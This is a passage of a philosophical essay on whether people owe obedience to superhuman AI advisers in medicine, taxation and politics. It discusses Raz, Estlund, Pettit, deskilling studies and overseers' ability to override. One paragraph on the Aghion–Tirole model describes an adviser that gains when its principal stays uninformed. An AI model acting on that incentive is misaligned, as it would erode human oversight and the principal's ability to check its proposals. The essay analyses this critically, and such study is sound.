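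On Enoch's analysis, giving a reason robustly requires certain complex intentions and a suitable normative background. Roughly, the colleague intends to give you a reason to read her draft, lets you see that she does, and intends you to have the reason because you recognise her intention. Adams describes commands in similar terms. A program that calculates doses from blood tests probably doesn't intend anything like this. The question is harder for a conversational system that plans its work, keeps track of what its user believes and can explain why it said something. Enoch's requirement may also be too strict, since small children seem able to make requests but probably don't form such complex intentions.

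Rabanos and Spaić (2026), in *The Death of the Legal Author*, argue that language models produce legal texts without intention and that these texts can still be law. They describe a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, who revealed in 2023 that ChatGPT had written an ordinance the council had passed. He had kept the text's origin from his colleagues. If the ordinance binds residents, it does so because the council adopted it. An AI's words could become a directive in this way. A hospital could likewise adopt a system's treatment plans as its instructions to staff, who would then have a duty to follow them, but they would be obeying the hospital rather than the system.

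### Whether an AI could have standing

Even if an AI system intended people to take its word as a reason to act, it would still need the right normative background. Adams describes strangers who tell smokers in the street, "Stop smoking!" A natural response is "Just who do you think you are?", even though the advice is good and the strangers may intend it as an order.

Darwall would require much more than intentions. He holds that people can make demands on each other only if both are free and rational, able to recognise a valid claim and to answer for how they respond to it. Some future AI system might meet this condition. It would then have the standing of any member of a moral community, for example to demand that others keep their promises to it. But your neighbour has that standing too, and it doesn't entitle her to decide how much warfarin you take. An AI that gave good advice would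 therefore not gain the right to command us by being a person.

Adams's conditions are more specific. Suppose your companion on the hike knows as little medicine as you do, but you have a phone with a medical AI that works offline and judges better than any doctor. You have a duty to help the injured hikers, and you are more likely to succeed by following the AI. It meets the duty and precedence conditions as easily as your friend did, but it may not meet the acceptance condition. It can display the words "I take full responsibility", but it has no licence to lose and no money to compensate anyone. Some philosophers might count it as acceptance if the AI is stably disposed to consider the costs of its instructions, since Adams requires only a minimal understanding of what is at stake. If the AI lacks even that, it has no authority over you. It might also fail the trustworthiness condition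 if its developer had trained it to serve some other end, as with the adviser that favoured a business partner's heart valves.

Institutions can avoid this problem. Adams thinks that a government or an agency can be committed to the right reasons through its rules, public justifications and procedures for correcting abuses, even if particular officials are not. A health service could test an AI system, publish its errors, hear complaints and compensate people for harm. The service might then satisfy all four conditions when it instructs doctors to follow the system in certain cases. Its authority would depend partly on the system's accuracy, but people would hold the service to account, and the service could withdraw the instruction.

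### What a doctor owes her patient

So it is doubtful that people have a duty to obey a superhuman adviser, though they can still have a duty to others to use the best judgment available. In *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making* (2021), Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch argued that if AI systems come to judge better than doctors, doctors may be obliged to rely on them. But if a doctor can't understand how a system reached its conclusion, she can't properly discuss the reasons for it with her patient, and they thought this would conflict with the ideal of patients and doctors deciding together.

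Suppose a man sees his doctor about back pain, and she decides that he has strained a muscle. An AI system that is much more accurate in such cases reports a 20 per cent chance of a spinal infection and recommends a scan that day. She has no evidence that the system lacks, but she ignores the recommendation because she dislikes being corrected, and the infection leaves the man unable to walk. He has a serious complaint against her and could demand an explanation, sue her or forgive her, but nobody would say that she had also wronged the AI system.

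The doctor's duty to her patient to use the best available judgment differs from a duty to obey the system. If she had told him about the risk and he had chosen to wait, he would have released her from the duty, though the system's recommendation would have been the same. If the hospital replaced the system with a better one that gave a different recommendation, she would have reason to follow the new one immediately, because she never owed the old one anything. And if a colleague telephoned with a test result that the system did not have, she might owe it to her patient to depart from the recommendation, because using the best available judgment includes using such evidence well.

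Doctors who follow today's systems blindly could break the same duty, because the systems sometimes leave out useful steps that doctors think of, as Wu and colleagues found in their study of treatment plans. For now, a doctor's duty to her patients is therefore more often to consult a good system, and to have a reason for any departure from it, than to accept everything it recommends. The balance will shift if the systems improve and doctors have less to add.

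It is also unclear whether anyone can have a duty to *believe* a machine's diagnosis. Himma argues that moral obligations apply to what people do, since nobody can choose to find evidence convincing, though people can be obliged to look for it. If he is right, the doctor's obligation is to act. She can order the scan while doubting that her patient has an infection, and she can tell him that the system disagrees with her. This eases the conflict that worried Bjerring and Busch. She may be unable to explain how the system arrived at 20 per cent, but she can tell him what the infection would do to him, what the scan involves and how often the system has been right.

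Her duty also covers diagnosis more fully than treatment. If the scan reveals a tumour and the system recommends surgery, its estimate of how long the patient would live with and without the operation is the best information she can give him. But he might prefer a shorter life without months in hospital. She would wrong him by hiding the estimate or by treating the recommendation as a decision he had to accept.

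Tom has no patients, but he drives a bus. If he took too little warfarin and had a stroke at the wheel, he could kill his passengers. He therefore owes it to them to take a safe dose, and the dose the system recommends is his best evidence of what is safe. When he retires, he will no longer have this duty to them, though the system will be as accurate as before.

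## Authority over a whole people

Step 6 of the argument for obedience is that an adviser with authority over one person can also have authority over a whole people. On this view, if a superhuman adviser could bind Tom to a dose of warfarin, it could bind a country to a tax rate. But Raz's test applies to people one at a time and can give different results for two neighbours. For this reason, he doubted that any state has all the authority it claims and denied that there is a general obligation to obey the law. Coke (2018) thinks Raz's theory is a good alternative to theories based on consent, but worries that it may justify people in obeying selectively, depending on which reasons apply to them. The same worry applies to an adviser whose only claim to authority is good judgment.

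### Three citizens and a tax rate

Imagine a country of ten million households with a flat income tax that pays for its hospitals. The average household earns £40,000. The finance ministry asks an AI adviser what the rate should be, and the adviser makes these forecasts:

| Tax rate | Average household's income after tax | Average wait for an operation |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | £30,000 | 30 weeks |
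| 30% | £28,000 | 18 weeks |
| 35% | £26,000 | 10 weeks |
| 40% | £24,000 | 8 weeks |

It recommends 35 per cent.

Amara, a nurse, thinks that shortening the average wait by a week is worth £300 a year from each household. She knows little about public finance and had favoured 40 per cent. But the rise from 35 to 40 per cent would cost the average household £2,000 and shorten the wait by only two weeks, or £1,000 for each week saved. The rise from 30 to 35 per cent costs £250 for each week saved. By her own standard, 35 per cent is the best of the four rates, and she would have chosen badly without the adviser.

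Bruno, an accountant, has the same aims as Amara, but several surgeons among his clients have told him they will move abroad if the rate goes above 30 per cent. He estimates that without them the rise to 35 per cent would save only four weeks, at £500 each, making 30 per cent the best rate. He should tell the adviser, which may answer that surgeons often threaten to leave but seldom do. Until he has asked, he has some reason to doubt its recommendation.

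Clara, a bakery owner, accepts every forecast in the table, but she thinks people have a strong claim to what they earn and that cutting the average wait by a week is worth only £100 a household. Even the rise from 25 to 30 per cent costs £167 for each week it saves, so she favours 25 per cent, and more accurate forecasts would not change her mind.

If the adviser has authority over any of the three, it has authority over Amara. On Raz's view, reasons are facts, so Clara could be mistaken about how much people's claim to their earnings matters. If she is, she too might act better by following the adviser, but she cannot check whether its values are better than hers.

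### An adviser with few followers

Even Amara has no duty to pay 35 per cent just because the adviser recommends it. If the legal rate stayed at 30 per cent and she sent the ministry another 5 per cent of an average income, or £2,000 a year, she would shorten the average wait by about half a second. The adviser forecast what would happen if everybody paid, so its forecasts give her a good reason to vote for 35 per cent but almost no reason to pay it alone.

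Governments can get nearly everybody to pay taxes, and much of their authority comes from this ability to coordinate people. On Raz's definition, people face a coordination problem when nearly all of them have good enough reason to do whatever most of the others will probably do. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* (Hershovitz 2003) gives the standard example of which side of the road to drive on. A government that can enforce a rule about this may have authority over drivers even if its judgment is no better than theirs. Taxation fits the definition less neatly because Clara might like it best if everyone else paid and she did not, but Amara's reason to pay does depend on other people paying.

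In the evacuation described earlier, an AI system got 800 cars out of a valley before a flood by splitting them evenly between two bridges. Suppose instead that only 80 drivers consult the system and the other 720 head for the south bridge out of habit. The system would send its 80 followers north, and they would be across in 12 minutes. But the south bridge can carry only 600 cars in the 90 minutes before the flood, so 120 would be left in the valley. A mayor with much poorer judgment might send 500 cars to one bridge and 300 to the other, but if all the drivers obeyed her, everyone would be out in 75 minutes.

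A superhuman adviser would know this, and would probably tell its followers to obey the mayor. It could gain the mayor's kind of authority only by gaining her followers. A parliament could supply them by making the adviser's recommendation law, but then people would have to pay because parliament had passed the law. If parliament rejected the advice and set the rate at 30 per cent, they would have to pay that rate instead.

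### Different citizens, different experts

A defender of step 6 might reply that if everyone has reason to obey the adviser because of its expertise, and does so, coordination will follow. Viehoff argues in *Authority and Expertise* (2016) that people in a divided society will not all have reason to obey the same expert.

His argument starts from the idea that the point of following an expert is to compensate for one's own poor judgment. This works only if a person is better at recognising whom to obey than at judging the question herself. Viehoff adds that she usually has to be quite a bit better, because experts also make mistakes. That may be slightly too strict. The driver with ten navigation apps finds the best route 70 per cent of the time by herself, and the one good app finds it 95 per cent of the time. If the other apps were always wrong, she would need at least a 74 per cent chance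 of picking the good one to do better by following an app. Since they are right 40 per cent of the time, a 55 per cent chance is enough, though she still needs some ability to tell the apps apart.

Political authority also requires citizens to converge on one expert. The philosopher Leslie Green emphasised that states claim to regulate the vital interests of everyone in their territory. If Amara ought to obey one expert and Clara another, neither expert has political authority over the country.

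Viehoff thinks different people will probably have reason to obey different experts, because political questions are partly moral. A doctor who tells another passenger on a plane how to revive someone after a heart attack needs only medical knowledge, since the passenger already has a duty to help. But a tax law tells people to pay 35 per cent whether or not they want shorter waits, so whoever sets the rate has to judge how much shorter waits matter compared with people's earnings.

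A person who cannot make shoes can still tell whether they fit, but moral judgment has no such separate test. Clara can assess somebody's past moral decisions only by thinking hard about the same questions and seeing whether she agrees, and Amara will often reach different conclusions when she does the same. They could look for qualities that both can recognise, such as freedom from bias, but many people have those. A fine sense of fairness might identify a single best judge, but Amara and Clara would disagree about who had it.

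People might also obey an expert without knowing that she is one, as small children obey their parents. Viehoff doubts that this could work for long in politics. People who wanted power would acquire whatever feature citizens used to decide whom to obey, without acquiring the expertise, and citizens who never knew why obedience had served them well would not notice when it no longer did. A public habit of accepting whatever "the ministry's system" recommended would have the same weakness, because people would go on obeying the system even if the developer replaced the model with a worse one under the same name.

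### One AI for everyone

An AI that outperformed every human expert would weaken the part of this argument that relies on a large country having many plausible experts for citizens to choose from. On factual questions, the AI might have no serious rival. But Amara and Clara already accept the same forecasts and still disagree about whether a week is worth £300 or £100.

Viehoff allows that moral expertise can sometimes show in a track record. If someone notices that a friend's quick judgments usually match her own conclusions after days of reflection, she has reason to trust the friend when she has no time to reflect. An AI might give millions of people the same reason to trust it. But if Amara and Clara would still disagree after any amount of reflection, no single answer can match what both would conclude. The AI could satisfy them only by telling Amara 35 per cent and Clara 25, which would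 leave the country without a tax rate even if everyone followed the AI's advice.

In practice people can also choose between systems. Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describes an experiment that gave four language models three versions of the trolley problem. All four were more willing than human participants to divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five. Only Claude was very hesitant to push a heavy person off a footbridge to stop the trolley, or to sacrifice one patient to save five. Telling the models which moral principles to apply had a clear effect on Gemini and little on Llama. The experiment dates from 2025 and the models are old, but if current systems differ in similar ways, Clara can look for one that agrees with her.

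A country can still take expertise into account when it fills its offices. Viehoff separates the claim that people must obey experts because they are experts from the claim that experts should hold offices whose authority comes from something else, such as the need for coordination. He denies that expertise gives anyone a right to an office, since a letter of congratulations could honour it just as well. But voters have some reason to prefer reliable officials. People benefit from an official's good judgment even if they can't recognise it, provided they already have reason to obey whoever holds the office.

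A parliament could therefore set up a tax commission and instruct it to consult the adviser. Any duty to pay would come from the commission's legal powers. Viehoff warns that people who write constitutions make choices that last for decades, while the qualities that officials need can change. This problem is greater with AI, because a constitution that named the best system of 2026 could be out of date within a year.

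### "What makes you boss?"

Viehoff's objection would be much weaker if citizens came to recognise the same expert. David Estlund instead asks how knowing best could give anyone a right to rule. Epistocracy is rule by those who know best, and Lippert-Rasmussen (2012), in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, sets out the argument for it that Estlund opposes.

1. Answers to political questions can be true or false.
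2. Only a small elite knows the true answers.
3. If the answers can be true or false, those who know them should rule.
4. So the elite should rule.

Many democrats deny the first premise by saying that politics is a matter of preference, or deny the second by saying that knowledge is evenly spread. Estlund finds neither reply conclusive, and the second reply would be hard to use against a superhuman adviser. He instead rejects the third premise.

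In a 2006 exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan on Cato Unbound, Estlund imagined Caplan arguing that economists know best and should therefore have more votes. He called this the expert/boss fallacy and compared it with saying, "I'm right about what the law should be. Therefore I should rule." The inference works only if whoever knows best may make laws and force others to obey them. Estlund tested this principle on Catholics. If it were true, we could decide whether Catholics had a right to rule everyone else simply by deciding whether they were correct. That seems wrong, and Estlund thought the principle was no better when applied to economists. It seems no better when applied to an AI system.

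Estlund holds that expertise can justify political power only if the claim to expertise is acceptable to all qualified points of view. These include a wide range of opinions that are neither crazy nor vicious, though many are mistaken. He conjectured that no division of citizens into those who know and those who don't would meet this condition. Educated people might share a bias that nobody has yet thought to look for, and a citizen can reasonably suspect this even if she is wrong.

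An AI might pass this test more easily than economists would, because calling it wiser than everyone does not rank one citizen above another. Amara and Clara can both admit that it forecasts better than they do. But calling it right about how to weigh earnings against waiting times would rank Amara above Clara, because its recommendation fits Amara's values and not Clara's. Clara could also reasonably suspect that its developers had trained their own politics into it.

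Lippert-Rasmussen argues that Estlund's requirement does not block every form of epistocracy, and that he overlooked some plausible ones. Viehoff reports the further complaint that there may be no principled way to separate qualified views from unqualified ones. If Clara's opinion of taxation counted as unqualified, Estlund's requirement would not protect her.

The third premise may be false for a simpler reason. Lippert-Rasmussen points out that the available options can depend on who is choosing, so a second-best choice from a good set may be better than the best choice from a poor one. Suppose experts would choose the ideal tax rate, which would raise £100 billion if everybody paid in full, and voters would choose a rate that would raise £95 billion. If people pay 80 per cent of what they owe when experts set the rate and 90 per cent when they have voted on it, the experts' rate raises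 £80 billion and the voters' rate £85.5 billion.

Some evidence suggests that having a say makes people more willing to pay taxes. In another experiment Engel describes, participants earned money from a tedious task and were supposed to give 30 per cent of it as a tax to one of ten organisations. They could pay for a say in which organisation received it. The more influence they had, the more of the tax they paid. Still, this argument counts only against imposing the adviser's answer, since an adviser that foresaw the tax evasion could recommend holding a vote.

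### Deciding together

Suppose parliament debates the adviser's forecasts and votes for 30 per cent. According to Hershovitz, Raz's normal justification thesis misses what makes such a decision binding. Under the thesis, authority depends only on whether people would act better by following a directive, regardless of how anyone arrived at it. That is reasonable for a doctor, since her patient needn't care whether she read the research herself or asked a colleague. But people object to a government that decides important matters in secret, even when it decides well.

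Hershovitz also thinks that Raz starts from the wrong question. Raz asked what could justify holding some people duty-bound to obey others, which assumes that rulers and subjects are different people. In a good democracy people bind themselves, much as a couple do when they decide together where to live. A government might therefore satisfy Raz's test and still be illegitimate, or fail it and be legitimate. Hershovitz accepts limits to this, since a fair procedure that kept producing disasters would undermine the autonomy and respect that made it worth having. He leaves open whether people who lose a vote have bound themselves. A later article, *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, also casts doubt on any account of political authority that leaves out the morality of its procedures.

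Thomas Christiano, who devised the case of George and the Nazis, argues that the losers should accept the result because justice requires public equality, meaning that institutions must treat people as equals in a way those people can see. Citizens disagree about what equal treatment involves, and they tend to favour arrangements that suit people like themselves. An equal say in making the law is one form of equal treatment that Amara and Clara can both recognise, whatever they think of the tax. If Clara refuses to pay because her side lost, she puts her judgment above everyone else's. A minister who ignored the vote and imposed the adviser's 35 per cent would do the same on behalf of those who agreed with the machine. On Christiano's view, a majority loses its authority if it violates public equality, for example by taking away a minority's right to vote.

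A defender of Raz could say that people have reason to respect fair procedures, so obeying the vote helps them act on the reasons they have. Hershovitz objects that this would make Raz's thesis empty, because it could then fit any true theory of legitimacy. He adds that Raz treated the choice of a career as an exception to the thesis, which would have been unnecessary if the thesis already counted the value of how people decide. Even if the defence succeeds, it does not support the adviser's authority, because if respect for the vote is among Clara's reasons, she would act on her reasons less well by following the adviser against it.

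Instrumentalists, such as the philosopher Richard Arneson, reply that what matters is whether those in power use it well. In the example, parliament's choice makes the average patient wait eight weeks longer than the adviser's would. Some of those patients are children, who had no vote and do not benefit from adults having an equal say. Raz was close to this position. He thought participation was valuable enough to justify somewhat worse decisions, but wrote that democracy "relies, for its legitimacy, on its ability to deliver sound decisions".

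The participants in the tax experiment seem to have been instrumentalists as well. Most of them correctly expected to find other people's choices of organisation acceptable, and Engel concludes that they paid for influence mainly to send the money where they wanted it to go. But what people want from a vote may not be what makes its result binding. The participants also mostly expected to like the outcome, whereas Clara expects to dislike hers. To persuade her, an instrumentalist would have to show that eight weeks' less waiting is worth £2,000 a household, which is the question the vote was meant to settle. The instrumentalist reply is stronger when people already agree on what counts as a good result, as they would about keeping a flood out of the valley.

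### What the public should be able to find out

If parliament adopted 35 per cent on the adviser's recommendation, citizens might want to know where the figure came from. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that those who govern with computational systems owe citizens an explanation. On his account, people who hold power must not only have good aims but also follow proper procedures and have the right to use that power, and any reasonably competent citizen should be able to find out whether they do.

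Lazar illustrates the point with a town that secretly selects a hundred residents at random as litter constables and keeps no record of who they are. One of them orders you to pick up rubbish you didn't drop. You cannot check whether she is a constable, and Lazar doubts that she has given you any reason to obey. Raz's knowability condition would support a similar conclusion, but Lazar's reason has more to do with equality. He argues that people are not living as equals if they cannot tell whether those in power are treating them as equals. So the ministry owes its explanation to the whole community, including people who pay no income tax.

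For this, the ministry could say which data the forecasts are based on, how much the forecasts change under different assumptions, and who authorised the use of the system. It need not explain how the adviser's neural network works. It should also disclose the value judgments behind the recommendation. By recommending 35 per cent, the adviser accepted a cost of £250 a household for each week saved but rejected a cost of £1,000, so it valued a week at somewhere between the two. Clara may want to dispute that valuation, but the recommendation itself does not state it.

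Explanations can expose simpler faults too. In Australia's "Robodebt" scandal, an automated system sent thousands of people notices to repay welfare benefits. Lazar recounts that a court case revealed the system had been averaging their incomes, which it should not have done.

Some critics reply that accuracy matters more than explanation when the stakes are high. Most patients would prefer a drug that works for unknown reasons to a less effective one that doctors understand. Lazar answers that the same reasoning would excuse a wise dictator. Medicine is a special case, because trials can show that a drug works and patients usually have good reason to trust their doctors, who share their interests. A finance ministry can't run a randomised trial of national tax rates, and its interests may not match Clara's. Lazar also compares a country that relies on advice it doesn't understand to a person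 who lives by her horoscope and happens to do well. She governs her own life less than someone who makes the same choices and understands the reasons for them.

An explanation would still not give the adviser a right to set the rate. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, find that writers on automated decisions often confuse legitimacy with accuracy or expertise. They argue that we should ask what entitles someone to hold a power before asking whether they use it fairly. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, warns that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis of legitimacy. He uses "legitimacy" in Weber's sense, so his warning is a prediction about what people will accept.

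### Nobody's superior

Sparks and Jayaram (2022) argue in *Rule by Automation* that people who care about living as equals should welcome automated systems that administer the law. Human officials have discretion. If the law lets police search anyone they reasonably suspect, an officer decides what is reasonable, and the person she stops depends on that decision. A camera that issues fines for running red lights has no rank in society, so it can't be anyone's superior. It also has no private ends that it could use the rules to pursue. Clara might therefore want a program, rather than an inspector with a grudge against bakers, to assess her tax return.

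The argument draws on the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who observed that old laws have an advantage over new ones. The people who made the old laws are dead, and we have no continuing social relations with the dead in which they could rank above us. Sparks and Jayaram think we have no such relations with machines either.

An obvious reply is that people own and configure the machine, so its decisions express their will. Sparks and Jayaram answer that officials who must set general rules in advance have less power over any particular person than officials who decide case by case. They also require that elected representatives or their appointees introduce the system, that citizens be able to contest its decisions, and that it consider only factors everyone can accept. A bank's lending algorithm that met none of these conditions would merely encode the bankers' interests.

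The argument depends heavily on these conditions, which would make human officials more acceptable too. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar 2024) treats a person's relations with a bot as, so far, really relations with the people who design or deploy it. If a private company trained the tax adviser, the company's staff may have more influence over the value assigned to a week's wait than any voter has. Engel warns that the more governments use proprietary models to prepare laws, the more legislative power will shift to the firms that own them. Something similar has already happened in American courts. Stone and Mittelstadt note that the company behind COMPAS, a risk-scoring system, gained influence over pretrial detention that had belonged to the state.

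The case for automation is also weaker for a superhuman adviser than for a traffic camera. Sparks and Jayaram write about applying laws, but choosing a tax rate is part of making them. Consistency doesn't help with that choice, because a system could apply Amara's £300 as consistently as Clara's £100. Sparks and Jayaram also make an exception for highly advanced AI with something like a will. If the adviser had aims of its own and a country habitually did what it said, it might be a social superior after all.

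Sparks and Jayaram themselves feel uneasy about being judged by something that nobody can blame. They note that in a caste system, the upper castes judge the lower castes, who are not allowed to reproach them in return. Being able to resent and blame the officials who judge us may be part of what makes us their equals. A minister who sets the tax at 35 per cent has to face Clara's anger at the next election. If the minister can say the adviser chose the rate, Clara can still complain, but she may struggle to find anyone to blame.

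## Whether voluntary deference leaves people in charge

According to step 7 of the argument for obedience, people who defer by choice still rule themselves. A minister who blames the AI adviser for the tax rate can make the same point by adding that nobody forced the country to take its advice. Raz gave perhaps the best reason to accept this step. But a person can freely make a choice that leaves her with less and less to decide, so whether she still rules herself depends a lot on whether she can reverse that choice.

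### Choosing whom to follow

Raz replied to Wolff that people stay self-reliant if they use their own judgment to choose an authority, as they do to choose a technical device. In a passage that Kirby quotes, Raz wrote that authority is "not a denial of people's capacity for rational action" but one indirect way to achieve the goal of that capacity. A hiker who wants to go north can guess the direction from the sun or check a compass. If she uses the compass, she is still in charge of her walk, because she chose where to go, has good reason to trust compasses, and can put this one back in her pocket.

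Tom uses the warfarin system in much the same way. A parliament could do the same if it compared the adviser's past forecasts with the treasury's, found the adviser's better and voted to adopt the recommended tax rate. Kirby's dilemma limits this defence to people who have judged the authority for themselves. That includes the majority who voted for the rate, but not Clara, who thinks the adviser has the wrong values.

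Unlike a compass, though, a superhuman adviser can tell the hiker where to go as well as which way is north. Imagine a woman who studies the record of such an adviser when she is 20, concludes that it judges better than she does, and follows it in everything from then on. She used her own judgment to choose it, yet by the time she is 60 it seems odd to say that she is in charge of her life. Raz could correctly answer that she still has something to judge, because the adviser must keep passing his test, but she may have stopped judging it decades ago.

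Hobbes thought that a man who promises to follow counsel turns it into a command. Raz wouldn't have objected to such a promise, since he listed keeping promises among the things that self-reliant people do. But a promise changes who has to act. Suppose one parliament votes each year on whether to adopt the tax rate the adviser recommends, while another has passed a law that brings the recommended rate into force every April unless parliament votes to stop it. In both parliaments, 45 per cent of members want to follow the adviser this year, 40 per cent don't, and 15 per cent are undecided. If any motion needs the support of more than half of all members, the first parliament won't adopt the rate and the second won't stop it. The recommendation is no longer just advice in the second country, even though both countries chose their arrangements freely and received the same recommendation.

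Philip Pettit, a philosopher in the republican tradition, would care less about how the arrangement began than about who has power under it. In *Republicanism* (1997) he argued that a person is unfree if someone else can interfere in her choices at will, even if that person never does. The slave of a kind master may do as he likes, but only while the master stays kind. Pettit called this domination. To be free of it, people need control over those with power, for example through laws, courts and elections.

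A superhuman adviser that can only make recommendations doesn't dominate anyone by itself. But if a whole country follows those recommendations out of habit, and the adviser's developer can change them overnight, the developer has a power that the country doesn't control. On Pettit's view, it makes no difference that the developer has always behaved well. People's consent doesn't help much either, since a man who sold himself to a kind master would still be a slave.

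### How an adviser gains control without being given it

Economists have modeled how a person can lose control over decisions while keeping the right to make them. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's directors but limited control over them. Executives may in turn dominate the directors, and often rubber-stamp what their own divisions propose.

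In the model, a principal has the right to choose a project, and an adviser makes proposals. All the projects look alike at first, and some are so bad that doing nothing is better than picking one blindly. The principal investigates and finds her best project with probability E. The adviser finds its own favourite with probability e. If the principal is informed, she chooses for herself. If only the adviser is informed, she approves its proposal, because on average this gives her a fraction a of what her own best project would. If neither is informed, she does nothing.

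Suppose her best project is worth 1 to her and investigating costs her E²/2, so that each further bit of effort costs more than the last. Her expected payoff is then:

E + (1 − E)ea − E²/2

If she investigates slightly more, she gains the difference between choosing for herself (1) and leaving the matter to the adviser (ea). The extra effort costs her E. She does best to stop where the two are equal:

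E = 1 − ea

So the better the adviser is, and the closer its interests are to hers, the less she investigates. With a at 0.95, improving the adviser has these effects (figures are rounded):

| | Adviser informed half the time (e = 0.5) | Adviser informed 95% of the time (e = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| Principal is informed (E) | 53% | 10% |
| Adviser settles the decision | 24% | 86% |
| Nobody is informed, so nothing happens | 24% | 5% |
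| Principal's payoff | 0.61 | 0.91 |

The principal could reject every proposal in either column, so her formal authority hasn't changed. Her real authority has mostly gone to the adviser, and she is about 50 per cent better off. She stopped gathering information because it was no longer worthwhile, not because she was tricked or lazy.

She is unlikely to notice that she approves more proposals against her interests when the adviser is stronger. Suppose the adviser's favourite project is also hers 19 times in 20, and is otherwise worth nothing to her. With the weaker adviser, about 12 decisions in 1,000 go against her interests because she approved a proposal without investigating, compared with about 43 with the stronger one. Yet she overturns fewer of the stronger adviser's proposals, about 5 in 1,000 instead of 13. An observer might conclude from this that she almost never has reason to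 object.

In this example the adviser's ability is fixed. Aghion and Tirole let the adviser choose how hard to work, and found that a principal who checks everything discourages it from trying, and that an adviser may prefer its principal to stay uninformed. If the principal investigates, she chooses her own favourite project, which might be worth 90 per cent as much to the adviser as its own favourite. If she doesn't, the adviser gets its own favourite whenever it is informed. An adviser that is informed half the time therefore gains by helping her investigate, but one that is informed 95 per cent of the time loses. An AI system may have no such interests, but the company that sells it does.

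*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapted the model to an organisation with both an AI system and a human worker. The AI investigates on the organisation's behalf, and the worker decides how much effort to put into his own investigation. He puts in less effort when the AI is better, and he is more likely to "fall asleep at the wheel" if the AI has the final say.

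This can make a fairly good AI worse than none. Suppose the worker's interests agree with the organisation's to degree 0.95 and effort is as burdensome for him as for the principal. Without an AI, he always investigates fully and the organisation's payoff is 0.95. If the organisation gives the final say to an AI that finds the best choice half the time, he investigates only half as hard and the payoff falls to 0.74. The organisation is better off with the AI only if it finds the best choice more than about 95 per cent of the time. Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation may sometimes want a less reliable AI than it could have.

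The result holds only if the worker's effort falls quickly as the AI improves. If his effort hardly responds, a better AI is always an improvement. The result also gives no reason to keep anyone alert beside a perfect AI, because the organisation would hand it the decision. So the closer an adviser gets to perfection, the less the case for keeping people in control can rest on the quality of today's decisions.

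### Keeping an override and using it

Most people who override a much better adviser make their results worse. That is a good reason not to override the adviser, but a weaker reason to give up the power to do so.

The city's sluice-gate adviser saves it £1,000 on ordinary days but causes a £20 million flood on one day in 10,000. If the city paid £300 a day for engineers to keep watch, and they recognised three out of four of the disastrous recommendations, then over 10,000 days it would on average save £10 million, pay the engineers £3 million and lose £5 million to floods, leaving it £2 million ahead. If it followed the adviser blindly, it would lose £10 million. The £2 million gain would disappear if the engineers also overrode the adviser on one ordinary day in five because they thought they knew better, so the city benefits only if they override good advice less often than that.

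Those engineers rarely step in, and they are right when they do. But it can be rational to keep an override even when every use of it would be a mistake. Suppose a hospital rents a diagnostic system and could switch to a slightly worse rival at any time. Because the hospital could switch, the developer keeps the price low and the system good, so the hospital never gains by switching. If the hospital signed an unbreakable 20-year contract because it would never want to leave, the developer could double the price or let the system decline. Voters who keep re-electing a good government benefit in the same way from being able to dismiss it.

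Quigley makes a similar argument about law. If, as Raz thought, obeying the state is justified because it helps people act well, then people should obey automatically, out of a habit they can break, which is likely to have better results than excluding their own reasons altogether. Laws have to be general, so even the best states sometimes require the wrong thing, and a person needn't be an expert to notice. A driver who has waited ten minutes at a red light on an empty road can tell that the light is broken. Likewise, Tom can take his usual dose without thinking and still stop if the dose on the screen is 400 milligrams.

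In practice, keeping an override is close to Raz's suggestion that clear mistakes might not bind. But people can keep obeying out of habit after they have lost the ability to stop. For a real override, they need enough skill to tell when something is wrong, a workable alternative to the adviser, and the power to make the adviser stop.

### Enough skill to notice

The principal in Aghion and Tirole's model can always investigate as much as she likes, so if her excellent adviser disappeared, she would go back to investigating everything and her payoff would be 0.5. But real people get out of practice, and if she could now find her best project only 10 per cent of the time, her payoff would be about 0.09.

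Some evidence suggests that skills can fade quickly. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the tool, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so something else may have changed at the same time, such as the mix of patients or the doctors' workload.

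People may also fail to acquire a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library they didn't know. Those who had an AI assistant scored 50 per cent on a later quiz about the library, while those without one scored 67 per cent, and the assisted group was not significantly faster. Participants who used the assistant to understand the library did better than those who had it write the code. The experiment was small and measured learning over a single session, but new doctors, judges and engineers will be in much the same position if they train with a superhuman adviser.

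Noticing a mistake often takes less skill than doing the work. Nadia doesn't need a good ear to reject a report of a leak in a pipe that the company removed last year. But a doctor who can no longer spot small growths won't notice when the AI misses one. Raz's account allows people to practise by judging each case privately before they follow the adviser. This practice would cost money, though, and could be hard to justify financially because it never changes a decision.

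*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of how people defer to AI in daily life, addresses a slightly different question. It used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, for whether they could lead a user to believe something false about reality, hand over a moral judgment, or act against the user's own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Rates were much higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

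In some of these conversations, users asked Claude's permission for basic decisions, with phrases like "can I" and "tell me what to do". Others had it write every message in a romance and tell them how many hours to wait before replying, and they apparently sent what it wrote. A few regretted this, using phrases such as "it wasn't me". In conversations on which users had given feedback, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues could not establish why.

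Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. So a person's approval at the time is poor evidence that she is still in charge, although Sharma and colleagues note that it may reflect a real wish to defer. Developers who train their systems on such approval could end up encouraging people to defer more.

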